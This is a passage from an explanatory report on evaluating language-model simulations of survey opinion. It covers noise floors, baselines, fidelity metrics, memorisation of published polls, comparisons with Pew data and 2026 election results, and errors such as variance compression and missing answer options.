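The homogeneity test is less useful. Nearly every simulation fails it, including one with a distance of only 0.08. That comparison used about 4,900 real and 1,000 simulated respondents, enough to make even a small difference significant. The same shares would pass with 50 of each. The tester decides how many simulated respondents to create, so the result depends as much on that choice as on the simulator.

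### The noise floor

A more informative test compares the simulator's distance from the survey with the *noise floor*, the distance between two real samples of the same group. A tester with only one survey can estimate the noise floor by randomly splitting the respondents into two halves, computing the weighted shares in each, and measuring the distance between them. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

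This estimate slightly favors the simulator, because each half has only half the respondents. Suppose 400 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question. Two random halves will differ by about four points on average, but the full sample will typically be about two points from the true population figure. A simulator that gave the exact population shares would therefore score about half the split-half distance. A score at the floor is very good, but a simulator can score below it.

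The floor is much higher for smaller groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, computed it for groups in 15 Pew surveys. The average total variation distance between the two halves of a group was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, such as Republicans, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269. The noise in the survey results also rises with each added trait, so the increase in error doesn't show that the model is worse at simulating narrow groups.

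Ignoring the noise floor can make small groups look harder to simulate than they are. In the same study, rare combinations such as Republican atheists at first seemed the hardest to simulate. The raw error for Republican atheists was 0.277, but 0.099 of that was sampling noise from the small number of respondents. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for more typical groups.

Correlations need a similar limit. In the Baltimore study, the researchers ranked 22 questions by their average answer and by the gap between pairs of groups, then compared the simulated rankings with the real ones:

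| Ranking of questions by | Two halves of the real sample | Simulation and real sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Judged against the middle column, the simulation clearly falls short on average answers (0.71) but does about as well as the data allow on employment (0.57). The real employment ranking is unreliable because the survey had only 51 unemployed respondents. The conservative-liberal result is poor, but the real ranking is so noisy that no simulator could have done well.

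Sampling noise also makes real groups look more different from one another than they are, so a simulator can seem to understate group differences when it doesn't. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this by splitting each society's sample in half, averaging each half, and taking the covariance of the two sets of averages across societies. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so the covariance keeps only the real differences, and its square root is the corrected standard deviation. About a fifth of the variance between societies in that study was noise.

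The simulator's results also vary from run to run. Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran GPT-4o-mini four times on the same survey and found an average distance of about 0.119 between runs for the same group and question, which is more than the noise floor for single-trait groups. A tester should run the simulation several times and record the model version and the date.

### Baselines that any simulator should beat

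The noise floor shows how good a score could be, and simple baselines show how good it would be without any real simulation. Three cover most cases:

1. *Uniform shares* give every option the same percentage. A simulator that beats them knows something about the question.
2. *The national result* gives every group the country's overall shares. A simulator that beats it knows something about the group.
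3. *The nearest known group* is the one whose answers to the few-shot context questions are closest to the target group's, and the baseline copies its shares on the new question. A simulator that beats this adds something to what a user could get by looking up a similar group.

The second and third baselines use real answers to the question under test, which a user with a new question won't have. A simulator that does worse than these baselines may still be useful for new questions, but the test hasn't shown that it can tell groups apart.

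Many simulators fail at the second. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested 164 combinations of model, question and read-out on the World Values Survey, with several hundred narrowly defined groups from five countries. A baseline that gave every group the average of all the groups' answers was at least as accurate as the simulator in 157 of the 164 combinations.

For groups that combine two traits, there is a harder baseline. Rennard and Xypolopoulos add the two single-trait results and subtract the national one:

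$$\hat P_{AB} = P_A + P_B - P_{\text{national}}$$

If 60% of Republicans, 45% of women and 50% of the country support a policy, the estimate for Republican women is 55% (60 + 45 − 50). The paper sets any negative share to zero and rescales. With real shares for the single traits, this rule had an average error of 0.062, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini. A pollster who has results for each trait but too few respondents in the combined group could get a good estimate this way without a language model. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend benchmarking future tests against multilevel regression with post-stratification, the standard statistical method for estimating opinion in small groups.

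### Marginal, structural and individual fidelity

All the distances so far measure only marginal fidelity, which is how closely simulated answers match real ones on each question alone. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) separately tests whether simulated answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as real answers. These correlations are part of structural fidelity, which also covers how answers relate to respondents' traits. Individual fidelity, which is how closely each simulated respondent matches a real person, requires a separate test.

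A simulator that predicted every individual perfectly would have all three, but imperfect simulators often have to trade one for another. Suppose 70% of a group agrees with a statement and we know nothing else about its members. Predicting "agree" for everyone is right for 70% of people but makes the simulated group unanimous. Assigning "agree" to a random 70% reproduces the shares exactly but is right for only 58% of people (0.7² + 0.3²).

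Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found a conflict of this kind in real data. They gave three recent models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and had them predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. They measured individual agreement with *quadratic-weighted kappa*, which can be written as

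$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}\,(x-y)^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

where x is the predicted answer and y the real one, and μ and σ² are their means and variances. The denominator is the squared error to expect if the same predictions went to people at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that random assignment.

One test replaced a casual description of the person with a formal survey record. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.078 but moved its simulated distribution 0.038 answer steps further from the real one. Averaged over three positions for the person's party in the prompt, kappa rose by 0.046 while the squared error also rose slightly. Kappa can rise even when the predictions are no closer to people's answers, because more spread-out predictions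 increase the denominator in its formula.

The effect was small and unusual. Of 24 comparisons across models, questions and prompt changes, 15 showed a clearly better distribution and only two a clearly worse one, both for Claude on this question. The same formal prompt improved the distribution for the other two models. Still, a user can't assume that a prompt that improves individual agreement will also improve the percentages, or that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

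Huang and Lee also included a baseline for individual predictions, an ordered logit regression on the same six traits. Its kappa was higher than the language models' in four of six cases, and in the other two the difference was too small to tell which did better. The regression had the advantage of being trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions. But if a survey already has some answers to a question, a regression like this is the obvious alternative to a simulator.

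### Testing the differences between groups

*Population Fidelity* is a suite for one part of structural fidelity, how groups differ on a single question. It has three components. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real and simulated shares. *Adaptability* compares how far apart the groups are from one another, taking the median distance between pairs of simulated groups and dividing it by the median for real pairs. If the ratio is above 1, the score is its inverse, so doubling the differences is as bad as halving them. *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances, with negative values set to zero. It is high when the groups that are most alike in the survey are also most alike in the simulation. The overall score is the geometric mean:

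$$\text{PFS} = (\text{accuracy} \times \text{adaptability} \times \text{structure})^{1/3}$$

A single component near zero therefore drags down the whole score. Suppose three groups differ in how many of their members agree with a statement:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – |
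| Same share for everyone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0 | – | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences halved | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Differences reversed | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

All four simulations have the same average across groups, and the first two have similar accuracy, so an ordinary alignment score would not show what is wrong with them. Both score zero on the suite, for different reasons.

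The last row shows a weakness of the score. Its simulator reverses the groups, so the most supportive group becomes the least supportive. Adaptability and structure are still perfect because pairwise distances have no direction, and the simulator scores higher than one that puts every group on the correct side of the average but understates the differences. A tester should also check whether each group departs from the average in the right direction, as the Baltimore study did.

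In da Silva and colleagues' experiments, the median accuracy score was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. Structure was the lowest component in 159 of 164 cases. Some models exaggerated how much groups differ, but they rarely got right which groups differ. Fine-tuning models on German or Mexican survey answers did not raise the overall score on average. Training on Mexican data brought the average answer closer to Mexico's but did not improve the simulated differences within Mexico.

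These groups were defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, so their samples were small. This makes the measured distances between real groups noisy, which lowers the structure score even for a perfect simulator. Comparing two halves of the human data in the same way would show how high the structure score could go.

### Testing combinations of answers

The other part of structural fidelity is how one person's answers fit together. A bank that wants to simulate financially vulnerable customers, for example, needs to know how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. If p and r are the shares of people with each debt, the share with both can lie anywhere in the range

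$$\max(0,\ p + r - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, r)$$

Statisticians call these limits the *Fréchet bounds*. In the Pew survey that Wu and Xiao used, they run from 0 to 40.6%, so a simulator could get the share for each debt exactly right and still be far off on the overlap, which was actually 28.0%.

Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer. They simulated complete respondents by predicting one answer, adding it to the prompt and predicting the next. Using the earlier answers reduced the average error over all combinations from 15.3% to 13.5%, but the simulation put only 16.1% of people in the group of interest, those with both debts, which was little more than half the real share. A tester who looked only at the average error would have missed this.

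A simulator can distort the relationship between two opinions even when its predictions improve. Jev predicted people's views of corporate profits better when given their answers on whether the economic system was fair, but it linked the two opinions too closely. The odds ratio, which is 1 when two answers are unrelated, was 6.68 among real respondents and 9.90 in the simulation.

The study also includes a check that needs no human answers to the later questions. If a model's probabilities all describe one population, the order in which it fills in the answers shouldn't matter:

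$$P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid a,b) = P(c \mid a)\,P(b \mid a,c)$$

For three questions about race relations, reversing their order moved 11.9% of the simulated population to different combinations of answers. At least one of the two versions must therefore be wrong by at least half that, about 6%, whatever the truth is. The actual errors were 30.7% and 24.2%, so this minimum can be far too low. Models can also give consistent answers in both orders and still be wrong, so passing this check proves little.

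Wu and Xiao tested one version of one model on only 20 hand-picked two-option questions, so their results don't show how common such errors are. But the method works for any simulator that produces whole respondents.

### Checks before there is a survey

A user who has no human answers yet can still look for contradictions in a simulator's answers. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two kinds of check and try them on ratings of how harmful claims are to particular groups.

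The first is logical. If simulated women give a claim an average of 4 out of 6 and simulated men give it 2, the simulated public can't give it 5. For some mix of men and women, q, it must be true that

$$\mu_{\text{average}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

The weak version of the test requires the average to lie between the values for simulated men and women on most claims. The strong version requires one value of q to fit all the claims on a topic, since the proportion of men in the population shouldn't change from claim to claim. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed the weak test, meaning that the average could plausibly have been in the right range on at least 80% of claims. Nineteen passed the strong test. The weak test is probably too harsh when the simulated men and women nearly agree, because a little random variation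 can then push the average outside the range.

The second check compares the simulation with what the user already knows. Men and women should both find "a circle is round" harmless, but their ratings of claims about abortion should differ. None of nine models got both right. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on either topic. In one version of GPT-3.5, simulated women rated the abortion claims 3.42 points higher than simulated men on a six-point scale, but there was also a gap of 0.45 on the trivial facts. The check tests only whether there is a difference, so a gap of 3.42 passes even though it probably exaggerates the real one. Neumann and colleagues suggest running a small human survey when expectations are less clear.

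These checks can rule out a bad simulator with little effort, but they can't show that a simulator is accurate. A model that rates every claim two points too high for men, women and the public would pass the logical test.

### The Collective Intelligence Project's framework

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI, is developing a benchmark based on its own surveys. Its Global Dialogues are online deliberations held every two months with people from more than 70 countries. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, says the organisation plans to use the answers as ground truth for simulators.

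The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes how to test "digital twins", its term for simulated groups as well as simulated individuals. For a group, the tester gives a model the group's traits and some of its real answers, asks for percentages on a question the model hasn't seen, and compares them with the human result. In the post's example, the model is given young urban American women's views on emotional bonds with pets and fictional characters, then predicts how acceptable they find such bonds with chatbots.

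The framework's criteria are accuracy, adaptability and representativeness. Adaptability here means that predictions improve when the model gets more information about the group. *Population Fidelity* uses the same name for a different component. Representativeness means that the model does equally well for all groups. A test of adaptability would be especially useful for few-shot simulators because it could show whether a model uses the answers in its prompt or relies on the group's label.

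The post describes a pilot framework and a planned leaderboard, but it gives no results and doesn't specify a distance measure, a noise floor or baselines. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that there is also no agreed standard for what counts as "representative enough". The acceptable error depends on the use. An error of five points may not matter to a company choosing survey questions, but it can reverse the predicted result of a close referendum.

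### Memory and clean tests

Pollsters publish their results, and language models train on much of the web, so a model that seems to predict the answers to an old Pew question may be reproducing them from its training data. OpinionQA, the most common test set, has been public since 2023 and includes each group's answer shares.

It is hard to tell how much memorisation affects any one test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) looked for signs that models had memorised four well-known psychological questionnaires and found stronger signs for the two that researchers cite most. Remembering a questionnaire is not the same as remembering how the public answered it, but models are probably also more likely to have memorised poll results that were widely reported. Large errors are some evidence against recall. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that their models'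 errors for single-trait groups were about two to four times the noise floor, which doesn't fit with models repeating published tables word for word. A very accurate prediction for a published survey could come from memory or from a good understanding of the group, and we can't tell which from the score.

Hiding a survey's source is only a partial remedy, because the wording of the questions can still be recognisable, as it was in Wu and Xiao's test. They removed the survey's name and question codes from the prompts, which made Jev's predictions worse on one question and had no clear effect on others.

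A survey from after the model's training cutoff is a better test, but not if it repeats old questions. In the Baltimore study, 44 questions appeared in both 2025 and 2026, and ranking them by average answer gave nearly the same order in both years (a correlation of 0.98). A model trained on the 2025 results could therefore predict the 2026 ranking accurately just by repeating them.

A clean test therefore needs new questions, with predictions fixed before anyone answers them. To run such a test, the Baltimore researchers gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people and their answers to 258 earlier questions, then had it answer 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions, prompt and scoring rules on July 8, 2026, before the survey began, so the 1,161 residents who then took part could not have influenced the model's answers.

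The correlation for average answers was 0.71, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 for two statistical baselines that used only the 2025 data. But the simulated answer shares differed significantly from the real ones on 20 of the 22 questions. The researchers repeated the analysis without the ten questions that had also appeared in the 2024 survey. The correlation rose to 0.80, so memory of earlier results is unlikely to explain the success.

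These tests are slow because the tester has to wait for the survey, and each test covers only the new questions the pollster adds. With 22 questions, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from 0.34 to 0.90. Narrowing that interval would require repeating the test with other surveys that add new questions.

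## How simulated surveys have compared with real polls and elections

The Baltimore test covered one urban area and 22 questions. Larger comparisons come mostly from survey organisations. Pew polls the American public, Verasight sells surveys of its own panel, and Prolific supplies human participants for online research. They can test simulations against fresh human answers, but they also have a stake in the result, because a cheap simulator that worked would make human panels less valuable.

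Most of the simulators in these studies were given a list of traits or a detailed profile of one person. None were given the share of a group that chose each answer to related questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about few-shot simulators such as GPO.

### Pew's digital twins

A *digital twin* usually means a simulated respondent that answers from detailed data about one real person. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published by Pew on September 30, 2026, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of such twins with Pew's own polling and answered the title's question "not really". The twins, which worked from profile information, estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

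The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* bases this verdict partly on the twins' tendency to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. A user of such a survey would think these groups were more divided than they are, and on some questions would hardly notice that anyone disagreed with the majority.

Two days earlier, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model synthetic opinion.

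### The 2026 midterm elections

A forecast made before an election can be tested cleanly against the vote count, which has no sampling error. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) ran this test on 14 competitive races.

The team started from a table of 21 million kinds of voter, which they adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They drew 1,000 personas per state from it and gave only each persona's traits to GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, which estimated how likely the persona was to vote for each candidate. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared both the forecasts and that day's polling averages with the preliminary returns.

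| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates, so an error of 8.3 points on the margin means an error of about four points on each candidate's share. The error also has two parts, a lean common to all the races and a scatter around it:

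$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{average lean})^2 + (\text{scatter})^2$$

After removing the average Republican lean, the errors have a scatter of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Roughly two thirds of the simulation's disadvantage in squared error therefore comes from its stronger Republican lean. The simulation was not much worse than the polls at distinguishing between states, but it missed more of the national swing to the Democrats, as might be expected when simulated voters are initially matched to the previous election.

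The polls were inaccurate enough this time that a simulation could beat them. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that pre-election polls captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Still, 14 races in one year are weak evidence, because a single national swing affects all of them, and a difference of one correctly called winner could easily be luck.

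Verasight also compared the simulated voters with group estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The correlation was 0.79, so the simulation mostly got the direction of demographic divides right but understated their size. Its largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are harder to infer from party or past behaviour. The team generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before its publication, which will allow a similar test on subjects other than vote choice.

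Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), a group of political scientists mostly at the University of Amsterdam, used much more detailed personas in *Polling Without People*. They wrote synthetic biographies that included memories of major events and, for some personas, exposure to the news. The model then went through stages meant to resemble how a person answers a survey, first on whether to vote and then on whom to vote for. The team used multilevel regression with post-stratification to turn the answers into national and district estimates for the House of Representatives.

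The result was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits had produced a smaller Democratic lead, so the richer profiles moved the estimate in the right direction but well past the polls. Personas that based their judgements on news were more Democratic than those that saw none, though this difference was substantially uncertain. The polls underestimated the Democrats, so the forecast probably missed the actual vote by somewhat less than ten points.

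The two simulations of the 2026 midterms leaned in opposite directions. The lean depends on how the builder makes the personas and what the model reads before it answers, so a user can't assume, for example, that language models lean left and subtract a few points from every forecast.

### Adding more information about each person

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reviews three earlier experiments and adds a fourth. Verasight had spent the previous year trying to make digital twins work on ordinary survey questions. The errors below are average gaps, in percentage points, between the real and simulated share of each answer option.

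| Model | What the model saw about each person | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | demographic traits and party | 3 | about 4 points off on approval of President Trump |
| GPT-5 | the above, real voting history and one real attitude | several political questions | better on some, worse on others |
| GPT-5.2 | demographic traits, ideology, party and 2024 vote | 52 on six topics | 14.5 points |
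| GPT-5.4 | demographic traits, local area and five estimated attitudes | 16 political questions | 6.6 points |

In the first experiment, the result on presidential approval looked tolerable, but the model simulated about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him, and errors for small groups reached 30 points. On a question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, the model put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

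Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gave GPT-5 each respondent's actual voting record and their answer to one relevant question, and had it reason step by step. Of these experiments, this one came closest to using real few-shot answers, although the answers came from individuals rather than a group. The forecast of how people would vote in the midterms improved, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse. An extra fact can mislead a prompted model as easily as help it because the model, unlike an ordinary regression, isn't fitted to data showing how each trait relates to the answer.

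The fourth experiment, called THESEUS, was the team's attempt to give the approach its best chance:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from census records, each with a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Estimate each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits, using regressions fitted to about 15,000 real interviews.
3. Have GPT-5.4 state, for each simulated person, a probability for every answer to the 16 questions.
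4. Weight the results to match census figures and the interviewees' political attitudes.

THESEUS came within 2.1 points of the real result on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on which party people planned to vote for in Congress. Both errors were close to the noise floor that Morris and colleagues estimated for a real poll of 1,000 people. THESEUS was off by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained. It was also off by 11.0 points on the federal budget and 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC.

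The test favored the simulation because the real percentages came from the same 15,000 interviewees who supplied the attitudes, so the simulated public started with about the right mix of party loyalties and past votes. Those interviews would cost around 65,000 to 70,000 dollars on Verasight's panel, so THESEUS is not as cheap as it sounds. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

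Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error to mistakes in the estimated attitudes and the other 3.0 to the language model, though the error probably doesn't divide so neatly.

 Two errors on the same answer can cancel or compound, so subtracting one average from another doesn't isolate the model's share.

Step-by-step reasoning about each persona produced the largest improvement, from about 8.0 points to 6.7. In an optional version, the model also researched each question and estimated the national result directly. The method then shifted every simulated person's probabilities until the overall share was halfway between the personas' result and the direct estimate. For example, if the personas gave 40% and the direct estimate was 50%, the final share would be 45%. This helped on difficult questions about recent events, but it makes the personas matter less, because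 half the weight goes to a single guess about the whole country.

Prolific's researchers tested whether more detailed profiles are worth the extra effort. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics and also interviewed participants with an AI moderator. They then tried to reproduce the survey with no information about the respondents, with demographic personas, and with personas that included the interview transcripts.

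Simulating people from their demographic traits roughly tripled the error compared with asking the model directly for the overall distribution. Using the transcripts halved the loss of variety, but the result was still worse than the model's uninformed direct estimate. Having each persona give a probability for every option instead of one answer helped more, reducing the error by 35% to 48%. No method was as accurate as a second human sample, and post-stratification did not remove the remaining error.

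The method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at picking the most popular one. It might satisfy a client who only wants to know which of two slogans wins, but it would badly mislead one who needs the size of the lead.

Other projects report better results for individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reviews some of them. Twins based on interviews had a relative accuracy of 85%, while those in the Twin-2K-500 project got 72% of answers right, a relative accuracy of 88%. Relative accuracy compares a twin's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. These figures measure how well twins match individuals, which doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of what share of a group gives each answer.

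### SimBench and the effect of the model

Most pollsters' experiments cover one country and a few models. *SimBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests 45 models on 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. Each model sees a short description of the group but none of its answers. Chat models write their predictions as a table of percentages, while for raw text predictors the benchmark uses token probabilities.

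The score compares a prediction's total variation distance from the real answers with that of a uniform guess U:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,S)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction gets 100, a uniform guess gets 0, and anything worse is negative. For the ten respondents in the earlier example, the prediction without extremes is 0.20 from the real shares and a uniform guess is 0.30 away, so the prediction scores 33. (The benchmark divides by the average for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when real opinion is evenly split.)

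The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which means its error was about 59% of the error of a uniform guess. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so these scores are out of date as a measure of the best models' abilities.

The trends may hold up better. Within each family of models, each doubling of the number of parameters added roughly the same number of points to the score. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.94 with results on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with results on a mathematics contest. Better general models should therefore be better simulators, though Verasight's results with newer models show that this doesn't happen on every question.

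In *SimBench*, more reasoning before the answer made little difference. Claude's score went from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini went from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gain in THESEUS, where the model had to keep track of a long personal profile through a batch of questions, because *SimBench* gave it only a brief description and one question.

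The benchmark also compares 13 raw text predictors with versions of the same models that had *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree. The benefit shrank as opinion became more divided, and tuning lowered the score when the spread of answers exceeded about 0.8, where 1 is an even split. The average spread in the World Values Survey is about the same, so many ordinary survey questions are probably near the point where tuning stops helping.

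This result has several limitations. Answers were read from the tuned and untuned models in different ways, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of stating percentages. A weak model that spreads its answers evenly will also score well on evenly divided questions, as ada did on OpinionQA. The correlation of −0.94 between spread and benefit applies to averages over many questions, so it greatly overstates how well a user could predict the effect on a single question.

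### Which questions and groups go wrong

The accuracy of a simulated survey depends heavily on the subject of the question. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports the 52-question experiment, in which pollsters and market researchers were invited to submit any questions they wanted. The average error per answer option was 12.1 percentage points on politics and 23.4 on health care. Across all 52 questions, which had 305 answer options in total, the errors were large enough that about 43% of the simulated respondents would have had to switch answers on an average question to match the real respondents.

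| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests? | 2.5 points |
| Is capitalism working for the average American? | 3.4 points |
| Would you visit a "Trump Land" theme park? | 3.8 points |
| Have you experienced inadequate medical care? | 30 points |
| Do employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones? | 33 points |

Errors were small on questions where a person's party largely determines the answer, and the model had each person's party and 2024 vote. Two Democrats of the same age and income are much less likely to have had the same experience with doctors than to agree on those questions. The model did so badly on questions that let people select several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of the averages. It never chose an option that 40% of the human respondents had selected.

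*SimBench* shows a similar pattern over a wider range of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on American opinion in OpinionQA, 48 on the Afrobarometer surveys, 44 on GlobalOpinionQA and 20 on the Latinobarómetro surveys. It scored 5.5 on choices between gambles and below zero on ratings of jokes and on a test of Machiavellian attitudes. American polls are the easiest case, and a model is also most likely to have seen their published results in training.

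It is harder to tell whether errors come from a question's novelty or its subject. Verasight's worst result in the THESEUS experiment concerned events after the model's training, but the simulation also did badly on the budget and DC statehood, which are old issues. It did well on the Trump theme park, even though that question was hypothetical. Simulating answers to a new question seems manageable when those answers follow from party loyalty, but it is much riskier when people have to know about a recent event or weigh an issue the parties haven't taken clear positions on.

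Simulated results are usually less accurate for groups than for the whole country, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the national figure. In THESEUS, the average error rose from 6.6 points nationally to 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits. Sampling noise can't explain the larger errors by party, since the party groups are among the largest in any American poll.

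In *SimBench*, naming a group lowered the score by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious people are. These questions divide the groups, so the losses are probably smaller on a typical questionnaire.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), the most recent test, had less favorable results. It compared answers from three leading models with ten surveys of Americans and Canadians, using persona prompts for groups defined by traits such as sex, education and income. The models' answers were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. They were also less accurate for some groups than for others, including people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

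Simulated surveys have exaggerated the gaps between groups in some tests and understated them in others. Pew's twins exaggerated them, while Verasight's simulated voters understated them, and in THESEUS the simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split. Ratto found both errors in the same models, depending on the topic, and the models rarely showed correctly which groups differ most.

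## How simulated opinion goes wrong

The same few errors appear in these comparisons across different models, surveys and countries, and a user can test for most of them before relying on a simulated result.

### Answers that nobody gives

A very common fault is *variance compression*, in which the simulated answers within a group are less spread out than the real ones. Political scientists documented it in 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They gave the model the traits of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly each person would feel towards parties, races and religions. The average ratings were all within one standard deviation of the real ones, and their order was largely right. But on some questions, especially about races and religions, the simulated ratings varied far less from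 person to person than the real ones.

A pollster who plans a survey from such answers would interview too few people. To have a 99% chance of detecting a change of size δ in an average, at the usual 5% significance level, a survey needs roughly

$$n \approx 18.4\,\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. The political scientists worked through the case of a survey on whether partisans' preference for their own side had grown since 2012. The real data had a change of 7.8 points and a standard deviation of 31.4, which calls for about 300 people. GPT-3.5's answers had a change of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 16.1, so just over 30 people would seem to be enough.

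In the extreme case, no simulated respondent chooses a particular answer. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, calls this *support collapse* and looks for it in questions that let people tick several options. The simulated panels had up to 500 respondents, each defined by four traits. The three main surveys produced 128 pairings of an option with a model, and in 66 of them no simulated respondent ticked the option. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, though 22% of real respondents had. With two of three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, though 23% of real Germans did.

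Some empty options are unsurprising, because five hundred respondents with four traits each make only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and a model gives nearly the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. Among 57 independent people, an experience shared by 2.5% of the population would be missing about a quarter of the time (0.975⁵⁷ = 0.24). The chance that the emergency room would be missing is less than one in a million.

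Much of this is due to how the answers are collected. A model tends to give each persona its most likely answer, and a visit to the emergency room is probably not the most likely answer for any combination of four traits. When Doudkin asked the same personas for a probability for every option, none of the 128 options was empty, though any probability above zero was enough for an option to count as filled. The average error also fell by 4.5 to 7.3 points in all eight comparisons where respondents could tick as many options as they liked. On the German question, which allowed at most two choices, two of the models gave probabilities that added up to more than six choices per person. Their errors were well above those of the ticked answers until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down.

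Simulations can easily lose "don't know" answers in the same way, as Verasight found with its zoning question. A model trained on text about nearly every policy is unlikely to answer that it has no opinion. Evaluators often drop refusals before scoring, and if they also drop "don't know" answers, the alignment score won't reflect that the simulation lacks them.

Counting the options that no simulated respondent chose takes a minute and needs no human data. Where a survey exists, comparing the variance of simulated and human answers within each group will also detect milder compression.

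### Spread within groups and gaps between them

Compression within groups may also explain why some simulations exaggerate the gaps between groups and others shrink them. Suppose two groups of equal size answer two yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1: share of A and B saying yes | Gap | Question 2: share of A and B saying yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real groups | 60%, 40% | 20 | 80%, 60% | 20 |
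| Everyone gives their group's most common answer | 100%, 0% | 100 | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| The group label has 70% of its real effect | 57%, 43% | 14 | 77%, 63% | 14 |

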